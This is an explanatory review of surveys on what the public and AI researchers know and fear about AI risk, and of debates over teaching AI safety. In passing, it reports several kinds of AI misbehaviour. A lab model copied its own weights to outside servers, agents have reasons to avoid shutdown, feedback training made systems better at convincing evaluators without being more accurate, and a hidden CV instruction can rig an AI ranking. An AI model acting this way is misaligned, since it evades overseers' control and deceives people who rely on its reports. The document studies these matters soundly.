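# What the public and AI researchers understand about AI risk, and whether safety should be taught

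## What it means to know about AI risk

AI risk is the possibility of harm from artificial intelligence (AI), which may come from misuse, system failures, the effects of wide use on society, or systems that people can no longer control. Pollsters ask the public how much it knows and worries about these harms, and researchers ask the people who build AI similar questions. The answers inform a debate about whether degrees in computing, engineering and science should have to teach AI safety, the research and practice aimed at preventing such harm. Much of that debate depends on words like "aware", "concerned" and "safety", which researchers use in different senses.

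### Kinds of AI risk

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and "systemic" risks, meaning effects on society. We give loss of control its own heading because the evidence for it is of a different kind and people disagree about it far more.

**Misuse** requires a person with bad intentions. For example, an attacker can have an AI system search a company's software for weaknesses. In one competition, an AI agent (a system that plans and carries out tasks with little human help) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software.

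**Malfunction** needs no bad intentions. A chatbot that invents a drug dose for someone who asked in good faith has malfunctioned.

**Effects on society** can arise even when every system works and every user means well. One study found that four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs on an online labour platform had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%.

**Loss of control** means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. In the standard hypothetical example, a system copies itself to servers its owners cannot reach and keeps running after they try to shut it down. Part of this has happened in a laboratory study, where a model that had the opportunity copied what it was told were its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to new servers. Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems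 could not bring about the full scenario, but they used evidence published before December 2025, so their judgement does not cover the systems of 2026. Some experts think the scenario is implausible at any date, while others think it could end in human extinction. That would make it an existential risk, meaning a risk that AI causes extinction or a permanent, severe loss of human power over the future.

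Others divide the risks differently. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) has five headings: misuse and crime, information integrity, critical systems, social cognition and structure, and catastrophic and existential risks. The last heading groups harms by size and permanence, whatever their cause, so it covers both loss of control and the spread of dangerous capabilities. Bengio and colleagues would classify an attacker's use of AI to build a biological weapon as malicious use.

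The lists also differ in what they leave out. The World Internet Conference excludes military AI, while the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm, which the 2025 edition covered. Someone whose main worry is privacy would count as worried about AI risk under the 2025 edition but not under the 2026 one.

### Safety, ethics and literacy

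AI ethics is the study of what people ought to do with AI. It covers fairness, consent and responsibility, even where nothing has gone wrong. AI literacy is a person's knowledge of how AI systems work, what they do badly, and how to use and judge them.

A firm that uses AI to rank job applicants faces questions of ethics, safety and AI literacy. Whether the ranking is fair to older applicants is an ethical question, and on a broad definition also a safety question, because an unfair rejection is a harm. Whether an applicant can rig the ranking by hiding instructions in a CV is mostly a safety question. Recruiters need AI literacy to realise that the ranking may be wrong, but even a very AI-literate recruiter may never have heard of loss of control.

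People disagree about how much "safety" should cover. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) object to treating it as mainly the prevention of existential catastrophe. They think this may exclude researchers who work on safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field does, and turn people who doubt the extinction forecasts against safety measures in general.

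To find out what the field does work on, they searched two indexes of research literature up to 1 November 2023, followed citations outward from 11 influential papers, and kept 383 of nearly 2,800 papers. They sorted these into eight types of risk. The largest group, on noise and outliers, dealt with systems that go wrong when their input is corrupted or unusual. The smallest, on undesirable behaviour, included the papers that discuss existential risk directly.

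These proportions may be skewed. The search included AI papers with any word beginning "robust", which favours work on noisy data, although the screening kept only papers that also stated a need for safe AI. It left out the online forums and most of the preprints where much of the writing on loss of control appears, as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge. Their review still shows that a large body of safety research concerns systems already in use. They want existential risk to remain part of AI safety but no longer determine who belongs in the field.

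A narrower scope can also be justified because it focuses attention. Bengio and colleagues limited the 2026 edition of their report to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, where scientific understanding is thinnest, and left wider concerns to other bodies, such as a United Nations scientific panel. When one term covers both blurred images and extinction, it is also hard to tell which of them a university or survey respondent means.

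The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report* defines a safe system as one unlikely to cause harm through misuse or malfunction, which leaves out the job losses that the same report counts as a risk. Definitions can also affect survey results. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine-learning researchers, described safety to them broadly, as robustness, trustworthiness and behaviour that follows the operator's intentions. It warns that differences from a 2016 survey may reflect the definitions used rather than a change in researchers' views.

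### Three ideas from safety research

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked AI experts how well they knew several technical ideas, three of which often come up in arguments about loss of control.

**Alignment** means making an AI system pursue the aims that its designers or users intend. A capable system can still be misaligned. For example, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent went to the old spot instead. The definition leaves open whether the developer's, the user's or society's aims should count.

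**Instrumental convergence** is the tendency of agents with different goals to pursue the same sub-goals, because some sub-goals help with almost any goal. A system that schedules trains and a system that searches for new drugs would both get less done if someone switched them off, so each has a reason to avoid being switched off, even without a fear of death. The prediction concerns advanced systems that pursue goals, and people who expect AI to remain a tool without goals of its own reject that premise.

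**Scalable oversight** covers methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. This is already difficult on a small scale. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers more accurate. One proposed remedy is to have some AI systems check the work of others.

### Awareness, knowledge, concern, priority and action

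*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) starts its review of opinion research from the point that what people think about something differs from how they feel about it, and that neither translates directly into what they do. A finer division is useful for AI risk. This section illustrates it with the risk that people lose control of AI and an imagined civil engineer, Rosa, who designs storm drains for a mid-sized city.

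| What the question gets at | An example | Rosa's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness: having heard of the risk | Have you heard that people might lose control of AI systems? | Yes, on the radio |
| Factual knowledge: being able to explain it correctly | Which of these four statements describes alignment? | She picks a wrong one |
| Concern: how worried she says she is | How worried are you about this? | Very worried |
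| Priority: where she ranks it against other problems | Put these ten problems in order of importance | Ninth, well below housing and floods |
| Action: what she does about it | What have you done about this in the past year? | Nothing, and she drafts tender documents with a chatbot every day |

Rosa would look alarmed in a poll with only the concern question and indifferent in one with only the priority question. A change in one row also doesn't have to change the next. If she took a short course and learned what alignment is, she might become more worried, because nobody has solved it, or less worried, because the radio programme had exaggerated. Either way, she might still rank floods first.

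Specialists also confuse having heard of an idea with knowing it. Field's familiarity scale had five steps: never heard of it, heard of it, know a little, know a fair amount, and know it well. The paper's abstract gives a figure for experts who "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but in the body that figure covers only those who knew it well or fairly well. It therefore leaves out respondents who had only heard of the idea, though the scale counts them as aware of it. One of the tables also counts people who had only heard of an idea as having no familiarity with it.

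People overclaim when they rate their own knowledge. Dreksler and colleagues cite a 2022 Ipsos poll in which 6% of respondents said they knew "a great deal" about a political candidate the pollsters had made up, and another 6% said "a fair amount". A test with right and wrong answers avoids this problem, but its designers have to decide which facts matter.

There is little evidence on the last row of the table. In a database of 189 public opinion studies on AI from 2014 to 2023, 88% of the questions were about what people know or believe, 7% about behaviour and 4% about feelings.

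The distinction between knowledge and concern also matters for the **deficit model**, the view that people distrust a technology because they do not understand it, and so will distrust it less as they learn more. In debates about AI, people sometimes make the opposite argument, that ignorance causes too little worry. Field, for example, suggests that some experts doubt AI risk because they do not know the research on it. To test either claim, researchers have to measure knowledge and concern separately, preferably both before and after people learn something. If they measure only once, a correlation could mean that reading about AI risk made people worried, or that people who were already worried read more about it.

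### How the question shapes the answer

Surveys of the public and surveys of AI researchers seem to conflict, and part of the conflict may lie in the questions.

An open question, such as "What, if anything, worries you about AI?", lets people answer in their own words, so it picks up what is already on their minds. A closed question gives them a list of answers. Someone who has never thought about loss of control may tick it because it sounds serious, and someone with an unusual worry may not find it listed. Separately, a question can be prompted or unprompted, depending on whether it mentions AI. Many people who would say they are worried if asked "How worried are you about AI?" would not bring up AI if asked "What are the biggest problems facing the country?"

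Probability questions and ranking questions also measure different things. Two researchers may both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, yet one may find that figure horrifying while the other regards the matter as remote. The estimate also does not show whether either would fund safety work ahead of cancer research. Averages of probabilities need care too. If nine people say 1% and one says 90%, the mean is 9.9% and the median is 1%, and a newspaper can report either as what experts believe.

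Smaller choices in survey design can also affect the answers. An earlier question about crime can influence replies to a later one about safety. A definition or a pair of arguments placed before a question can shift the replies too, and people who quote the result often leave out what came before the question. People also answer questions on which they have no opinion. A "don't know" option lets them say so, but only 11% of the questions in the database that Dreksler and colleagues use have one.

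Survey results also depend on who replies. For a random sample of *n* people in which a share *p* gives some answer, the usual margin of error (at 95% confidence) is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If opinion is evenly split, the margin is about 3 percentage points for a sample of 1,000 people and about 10 for a subgroup of 100. This formula covers only chance variation, not any differences between the people who answered and those who did not.

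Self-selection bias arises when the people who choose to answer a survey differ from those who don't, and it can be much larger than the margin of error. Suppose 300 out of 1,000 researchers worry about loss of control, and 20% of them answer a survey about it, compared with 10% of the rest. The survey would get 60 replies from worried researchers and 70 from others, so it would find that 46% are worried when the true share is 30%. Inviting ten times as many researchers would shrink the margin of error, but the estimate would still be around 46%. Pollsters can weight replies to match the population by age, sex or education, but this helps only to the extent that interest in AI varies with those traits. Of 112 AI opinion studies in the database, 43% recruited people online with no quotas or adjustments, and 18% used a probability sample, in which everyone in the population has a known chance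 of selection.

Surveys of researchers are especially prone to self-selection. Field emailed 1,090 people, estimates that about one in ten replied, and acknowledges that people already interested in safety may have been more likely to reply. Field partly addresses this by reporting results for academics, industry staff and safety researchers separately. This keeps safety researchers' answers out of the academics' figures, but it cannot correct for worried academics replying more often than unworried ones.

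Students who sign up for an optional course on AI safety probably already cared about the subject, so their concern at the end of term is poor evidence of how the course would affect students required to take it.

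## What the public knows and fears about AI

Most Americans have heard a fair amount about AI. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 US adults between 16 June and 19 July 2026, 76% said they had heard, read or seen at least a moderate amount about it, and 5% said they had come across nothing at all. The share who had come across at least a moderate amount was 89% among adults under 30 and 69% among those aged 65 and over. Even among people who had not used AI in the previous month, it was 53%.

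People answer this kind of question loosely, though. Annenberg had asked nearly all of the same people in February and March, and the correlation between their two answers was only 0.56, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same place relative to the others. Some respondents will have read a lot about AI in the four months between the surveys, but others probably said "a lot" the first time and "a moderate amount" the second without much having changed. Their opinions about AI's effect on the country were slightly more stable, with a correlation of 0.64.

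### How people think chatbots work

Questions with right and wrong answers give a better idea of what people know. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and Tavern Research, a polling firm, asked 2,301 American adults several such questions. Mishra (2026) reanalysed their data in *How do people think AI works?*. About 86% of respondents knew that chatbots write text and answer questions. Only 39% knew that these systems learn to write from huge amounts of existing text, while 33% thought programmers had written rules for them.

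The next question was about what a chatbot does when it answers someone. Only 28% chose the right option, that it guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned. Another 45% thought that it looks up the exact answer in a database, so many people seem to picture a chatbot as a kind of search engine. A further 21% thought that it follows a script, and 6% that a human in the background writes each reply. Random choice among the four options would have got 25% right, but people were not choosing at random, since so few picked the human.

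This affects the mistakes they expect. A database may have missing or outdated entries, but it doesn't fill the gaps with court cases that never took place, as a system that predicts words can. The usual term for such inventions is hallucination. Of Searchlight's respondents, 51% knew what the term means, while 21% thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind. Some chatbots do search the web before they reply, which may have made the database option look reasonable.

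Using chatbots made little difference to how well people answered. Among regular users, 27% correctly answered the question about predicting words, and 49% of users knew the meaning of hallucination, compared with 52% of non-users.

A newer test had a similar result. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* surveyed 5,154 US adults between 5 July and 1 August 2026 and asked them whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. The average score was 48%. If "accurate" and "inaccurate" were the only possible answers, random guessing would do about as well. If people could also say that they weren't sure, 48% could mean that they knew about half of the answers and declined to guess the rest.

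In the same survey, 59% said they understood the basics of how AI works. Among daily users, 82% said so, yet their average score was 49%, one point above the whole sample's. Katherine Ognyanova, one of the researchers, concludes that use seems to raise confidence much faster than knowledge. But people who already feel confident about technology may also be the first to use AI every day, and the survey results are consistent with both explanations.

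Rutgers used an online sample with quotas, which may include too many AI enthusiasts. In that sample, 27% used AI every day, while 16% used it almost every day in Annenberg's panel, which was recruited by probability sampling and surveyed during roughly the same weeks. Part of that gap may come from the wording, but the 59% who claimed to understand AI is probably too high for the whole country. The sample should distort the test score less, because daily users scored about the same as everyone else.

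The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) described Americans' knowledge and experience of AI as "broad, but not deep". Pollsters working for the institute, a campaign group, surveyed 2,000 adults from 29 September to 5 October 2025.

People can be cautious about chatbots without understanding them. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a poll from 29 July to 10 August, only 20% of Americans said it was easy to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate. Someone who wrongly believes that a chatbot consults a database may still check its answers, perhaps after catching a mistake.

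These tests leave out most of what safety researchers worry about. They didn't require anyone to identify the correct definition of alignment or explain why a system might resist being switched off. The polls below measure only how worried people say they are about loss of control or how likely they think it is, and a person can answer both questions without having heard the argument that it could happen.

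The tests also covered only Americans. An older survey of 12,000 people in Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US measured how much people used AI products. Very few used them regularly in 2024, except 18-to-24-year-olds, according to a BBC story quoted in Slashdot's *Very Few People Are Using 'Much Hyped' AI Products Like ChatGPT*. Richard Fletcher, the lead author, saw a "mismatch" between the hype and the public's interest. Those findings are out of date, at least for the US, where 72% of Rutgers' respondents had used a major AI tool by the summer of 2026. The survey also doesn't show whether people in Britain or Japan share the Americans' misconceptions or fears.

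### Failures that people notice and miss

People might have a good sense of what can go wrong with a chatbot without knowing how it works. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) studied this with 960 people in the US in August 2025. They invented a chatbot called Waso and wrote 24 short scenarios about it, many adapted from reported incidents. The scenarios covered 12 kinds of failure, and eight experts checked whether each scenario illustrated the intended kind.

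Each participant read one scenario. In one, you ask Waso for recipes to cook for a friend with a nut allergy. Half the participants read only the situation and described something that could go wrong. The other half also read what went wrong (in this example, Waso suggested a recipe with a cereal containing nuts) and rated how likely that was in real life. Both halves then described a possible consequence.

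Of the answers from participants who had to think of a failure themselves, 27.8% described poor or unsatisfactory output and 26.7% described hallucinations. Participants rarely mentioned malicious use, how companies collect and use data, or companies' failure to explain what their systems can't do. Li and colleagues conclude that people notice failures they can see in a chatbot's answers and tend to miss those that begin earlier, when a company designs or releases the system. A few participants seemed to miss both kinds, including one who wrote, "I feel like AI is non biased and fact based."

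Participants in this study who didn't mention a failure may still have known about it, because they only had to describe one thing that could go wrong. Someone who wrote about made-up facts, for example, may also have known about data collection. Most scenarios also cast the reader as the person using Waso. As Li and colleagues point out, this may have discouraged people from imagining a user with bad intentions.

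The sample also leaned heavily towards people who use AI. About 93% of participants used at least one generative AI tool, and 85% had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of US adults in a national survey the paper cites. This probably affected which failures came up. Non-users mentioned data collection more often, and one objected that AI is built on "the theft of intellectual properties".

People thought of more risks when they were given a concrete scenario. Before seeing one, participants explained in their own words what they thought of generative AI's impact. The harms they mentioned most were job losses (12.8%), environmental damage (11.6%) and the loss of creativity or critical thinking (10.4%). After seeing the scenarios, they also mentioned financial, physical and legal harms. The same kind of failure could raise quite different worries in different scenarios. Participants worried about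 injury when Waso lacked common sense about nuts, but about people believing false things when it lacked common sense about African countries beginning with K. A poll that asks about "AI" in general may therefore miss worries that people would have if they pictured a particular use.

### How concern has changed since 2021

Since 2021 the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) extends the series with a survey of 3,488 adults on 22–28 June 2026. The table gives the percentage of each group who were more concerned than excited.

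| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Fourteen points of the 15-point rise among all adults came between December 2022 and August 2023. ChatGPT, released at the end of November 2022, may have contributed, but a yearly poll can't separate its effect from that of everything else people read about AI in those months.

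A change of wording doesn't explain the jump, because the new wording was already in use in December 2022, when the result was only a point higher than in 2021. The 2021 question described AI as computer programs that learn tasks such as recognising speech or pictures. Pew later dropped this description, according to a footnote in the Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026).

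Since 2023, concern has risen by 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. These changes roughly cancel out, so the national figure has hardly moved. Young adults were the least concerned group every year up to 2025, but in 2026 they were more concerned than every group except people aged 65 and over. The share of under-30s who were more excited than concerned fell from 25% in 2021 to 11%.

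A separate Pew survey from February 2026, reported by Good Morning America, also found that younger adults were more pessimistic about AI. 48% of adults under 30 expected it to have a negative effect on society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over.

Older people seemed more worried about AI in one survey than in another. In Pew's June survey, people aged 65 and over were the most concerned group. In Annenberg's survey, which was under way at the same time, only 30% of them expected AI to have a negative effect on the US over the next ten years, the lowest share of any age group and below the 47% among adults under 30. Pew asked about AI in daily life and Annenberg about the country's future, so a retired person who dislikes talking to automated phone lines but expects AI to improve medicine could give both answers.

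Fear of job losses may explain part of the change among young adults. In June 2026, 73% of adults under 30 told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs in the US over the next 20 years, up from 61% in August 2024. Among all adults, the figure rose from 64% to 71%. A Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) released in March similarly found that 70% expected fewer job opportunities. However, CBS News (2026), which polled 2,064 adults on 13–15 May, found young people somewhat less likely than older people to expect AI to reduce jobs.

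Young adults are also much less worried about their own jobs than about employment in general. In Annenberg's February–March survey, 29% of under-30s worried that they might lose their job or some of their hours to AI, while 58% did not. In June and July, 69% of under-30s told Annenberg they expected AI to have a negative effect on employment in general.

Pew asks respondents to weigh their concern about AI against their excitement, so the answers don't show how strong either feeling is. Someone who is mildly uneasy and not at all excited counts the same as someone who is terrified. News reports often overlook this limitation.

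Polls that measure a single feeling show different trends. In Rutgers' surveys, the share of Americans who said they were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in summer 2026, when half described themselves as worried. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI*, a think tank's account of its own polling, reports that the share who said AI made them feel worried had fallen over three years to around four in ten. We put more weight on Pew's series because it has used almost the same question throughout and Pew publishes its wording and methods.

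### The harms people expect

Annenberg also asked whether AI's effect on particular areas of life would be positive, negative or about equal over the next ten years. The table shows the percentage of respondents who, in June–July 2026, expected a negative effect. Annenberg counted people as non-users if they had not used AI in the past month, and as heavy users if they had used it many times or almost every day.

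| Area | Everyone | Non-users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal privacy and data security | 69 | 68 | 69 |
| Children's safety online | 61 | 66 | 55 |
| Employment and jobs | 58 | 58 | 57 |
| Accuracy of news and information online | 51 | 57 | 49 |
| Environmental protection | 48 | 54 | 46 |
| Education and skills | 40 | 49 | 31 |
| The US as a whole | 39 | 54 | 29 |

Heavy users were far less pessimistic than non-users about the country as a whole, but the two groups' views on privacy and jobs were almost identical. The samples were small (253 non-users and 483 heavy users), so a gap of less than about ten points could easily be chance, but the 25-point gap in the last row is unlikely to be.

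Heavy users differ from non-users mainly in expecting more benefits from AI. In education, 44% of heavy users expected a positive effect, compared with 14% of non-users. For medical research, which Annenberg covered only in February and March, the figures were 72% and 31%. Medicine was also the only one of the 13 areas in the two surveys where more Americans overall expected good than harm. So a heavy user may be just as sure as a non-user that AI will damage privacy, and still think it worth having. Non-users were also more likely to have no view on AI's overall effect (about 15%, compared with 5% of heavy users).

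Other surveys found smaller gaps in the same direction. Chapman University's annual survey of American fears questioned 1,221 adults between 7 and 21 April 2026, according to Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*. Of those who used AI at least weekly, 46% were afraid that it would harm the political process, compared with 55% of those who never used it. In Rutgers' survey, 48% of daily users were worried about AI, compared with half of all respondents. These surveys can't show whether using AI makes people more hopeful about it or hopeful people are more willing to use it.

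People often expect both harm and benefit from AI. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that 69.5% of Americans thought using AI in science and technology would have unintended harmful outcomes, and 51.7% thought it would have unintended benefits.

### Why so few people who expect extinction rank AI highly

Annenberg's 13 areas don't include loss of control or extinction. Between 29 May and 3 June 2026, pollsters for The Argument, an online magazine, asked 3,008 registered US voters about extinction. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. Only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues, and 25% thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two.

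Voters who expect AI to end humanity seem hardly more likely than other voters to treat it as a top issue. Of all voters, 27% think extinction likely and 25% think so without ranking AI highly, so only about 2% do both. That 2% is roughly 7% of the voters who expect extinction. About 4% of all voters rank AI in their top two but don't think extinction likely, which is between 5% and 6% of the remaining voters. These numbers are rough because the percentages are rounded.

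Other survey questions give very different impressions of how much people fear AI. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. In Chapman's survey, harm to politics from AI ranked third among fears, with 51.9% afraid or very afraid, and harm to the economy from AI ranked seventh, with 49.7%. Quoting only the 73% or only the 6% could make the public seem almost universally alarmed or not concerned at all.

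Much of the difference comes from the wording. Quinnipiac asked about what AI "could potentially" do. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% may well be very concerned about it but would not call it likely. The 73% and the 27% are therefore compatible, even before we allow for the four months between the polls and the difference between adults and registered voters.

Concern about AI is much less likely to show up in the ranking question, because voters could name only two issues. Someone who put AI third, after rent and healthcare, would count the same as someone who never thought about AI. Chapman's respondents didn't have to choose between fears. They rated each one separately, and the researchers then ranked the results. The order is uncertain, because the margin of error for a sample of this size is about 3 percentage points and only 2.2 points separate third place from seventh.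 AI's arrival in the top ten also doesn't show that fear of it has grown, because 2026 was the first year in which Chapman's researchers asked specifically about AI.

Some of the 27% may not hold a firm belief, since people answer questions even when they have no opinion. Li and colleagues' study suggests that answers can depend heavily on how risks are presented. Their participants judged most of the failures in the scenarios likely, whereas people in an earlier study that presented risks in the abstract judged most of them unlikely.

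Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, has another explanation. He thinks a danger stays theoretical until people see it in their own lives, and that opinion can then shift quickly. He points out that voters in the poll opposed a ban on automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. This fits his explanation, but it concerns jobs. People can't see extinction happen on a small scale in their own lives first, so concern about it may not change in the same way.

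Politics may also keep AI a low priority for voters. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that few Americans think either major party has an advantage in handling AI. Voters who see no difference between the parties on an issue have little reason to base their vote on it, even if it frightens them.

The phrase "don't care" in Jain's title seems too strong. The poll shows that people who expect extinction put other issues first. It doesn't show what they would give up to prevent extinction, which would be a better test of whether they care.

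When asked to choose between fears about AI, most people pick misuse or economic harm over loss of control. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. Voters in the Foundation for American Innovation's polling leaned towards worrying more about economic disruption than about AI falling out of human control. When participants in Li and colleagues' study wrote freely about AI's impact, they most often mentioned jobs, the environment and creativity. We would expect loss of control to come up even less often in response to a question that didn't mention AI.

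### Whether opinion moved after the incidents of 2026

AI agents acting outside their operators' control made the news between July and September 2026. Quinnipiac asked Americans an identically worded question before and after, in March and September, and the answers changed little. In September, 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and 34% thought the opposite.

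Questions about the speed of AI development also show no obvious shift:

- In February 2026, 63% of adults said that AI was advancing too quickly, according to the Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026).
- On 9–11 May, 71% said that it was moving too fast, as YouGov (2026) found. When YouGov asked a similar question on 29 May–1 June, majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents all said that it was advancing too quickly.
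- In the poll that Ortutay and Sanders describe, by The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research and published on 8 October, 64% said that it was developing too fast.

Pew's 63% in February and the 64% in the October poll come from questions too different to show whether concern rose or fell by a few points. Pew offered a "not sure" option, which 16% of respondents chose, while the three answers in the October poll add up to 99%, so almost everyone chose one of them. If we leave out Pew's unsure respondents, 75% of the rest thought AI was moving too fast, well above October's 64%. That doesn't prove that alarm has fallen, since unsure people who have to choose may favour "about right".

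Americans sometimes change their minds about AI within months. Between Annenberg's two surveys, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%. It rose by about the same amount among the 1,241 people who took part in both, so the change didn't come from a different mix of respondents. Over the same period, the share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42% to 39%, a difference small enough to be chance. Answers to a general question about AI can therefore stay about the same while opinion on a specific issue changes a lot. The second survey ended on 19 July, too early to capture most of the summer's news.

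This matters because the incidents were about loss of control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried about people using them to harm others. In the October poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. There are no earlier results on loss of control to compare with these autumn polls, so concern may have been this high since the spring or may have risen sharply over the summer.

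In Quinnipiac's autumn poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. Given four options for the pace of development, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. Yet CBS News found two weeks earlier that very few people wanted to stop AI completely, partly because most thought the US needs it to compete. Far more Americans seem to support a conditional pause than a permanent stop.

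## What AI researchers know and believe about AI risk

Unlike most Americans, people who train language models know that a chatbot predicts words, but they may never have studied the argument that AI could escape human control. Surveys seem to contradict one another about how worried AI researchers are. In one, about 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry. In another, the median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe on that scale was 5%. In a third, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. All three surveys predate the incidents of 2026.

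### How well researchers know safety research

On average, AI researchers say they are moderately familiar with AI safety when the term covers robustness and trustworthiness as well as control. In the survey for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, they rated their familiarity on a five-point scale, from hearing of AI safety for the first time to having worked on it. 68% wanted the field to have a higher priority, compared with 47% in a similar survey in 2016, though a change of definition may explain part of that rise.

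The 111 experts in Field's survey knew much less about the theory behind fears of losing control of AI than about machine learning. They rated how well they knew four ideas from safety research and four from machine learning. Most of the people Field emailed had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The rest were mainly PhD students and safety researchers from the fellowship programme that funded the study.

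| Idea | Never heard of it or only heard of it, all experts (%) | The same, academics (%) | Know it well or a fair amount, all experts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 33 | 30 | 47 |
| Scalable oversight | 58 | 63 | 23 |
| Instrumental convergence | 63 | 70 | 21 |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77 | 80 | 8 |
| Machine-learning algorithms | 0 | 0 | not given |
| Logistic regression | 2 | 0 | not given |
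| Empirical risk minimisation | 43 | 26 | not given |
| Markov random fields | 41 | 44 | not given |

Field's abstract wrongly describes the 21% for instrumental convergence as the share who "had heard of" the idea. Another 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it, which leaves about 16% who knew a little. So at least 37% had heard of it. The true share is higher if anyone in the 63% chose "heard of it", but Field doesn't report how that group splits between the two answers.

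Experts can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Empirical risk minimisation means choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training data. Anyone who trains a neural network in the usual way does something very close to this, yet 43% of the experts barely recognised the name. Similarly, 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is a central prediction of instrumental convergence, but fewer than half as many said they knew that term well. Coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed, is a niche idea even within safety research, so the 77% in that row is not alarming.

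Safety researchers, in turn, were slightly less familiar than other experts with the machine-learning ideas, especially difficult ones such as Markov random fields, which represent how variables depend on one another.

Comparisons between Field's groups involve very few people. Field reports that 66.3% were academics, 16.3% worked in industry and 9.3% were safety researchers. These percentages fit a total of 86 people, not 111, which would mean 57 academics, 14 people in industry and eight safety researchers.

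### AI as a tool or an agent

Field also asked the experts how far they agreed with nine statements about AI, and found two sets of beliefs that tended to go together:

- **The "controllable tool" view** combines three beliefs: future AIs will be tools without goals of their own (37% agreed), people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly (35%), and talk of catastrophic risk is generally overstated (43%).
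- **The "uncontrollable agent" view** combines the belief that self-preservation drives will emerge (51%) with the belief that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (77%).

Experts who leaned towards the first view also tended to want artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner. Field defined AGI as AI that does better scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

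The two views are patterns in the answers, and many experts hold parts of both. Since 43% thought catastrophic risks were overstated and 77% thought researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20% must have agreed with both. These experts might think newspapers exaggerate the danger but still want their colleagues to take it seriously.

Experts who were more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Field nevertheless suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

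Worry may instead lead people to read about AI risk. The handful of safety researchers could also account for much of the correlation, because they know the vocabulary and almost all reject the claim that the risks are overstated. They averaged 1.57 and academics 3.27 on a scale where 5 means strong agreement with that claim. If the safety researchers were also two steps more familiar with the term than the other experts, a rough calculation gives a correlation of about −0.15, even if familiarity made no difference to the other experts' views.

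Of the experts who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. With about 26 people in the first group, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but safety researchers probably account for part of it.

An experiment can separate the effect of reading from the reasons people read, and Field included a small one. Each participant read one of four passages, chosen at random:

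- an excerpt by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, on the problem of alignment;
- a warning by Bill Joy, a computer scientist, that deals mostly with other technologies;
- a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee;
- a *WIRED* article about preventing malicious use of AI, which mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk and served as the comparison.

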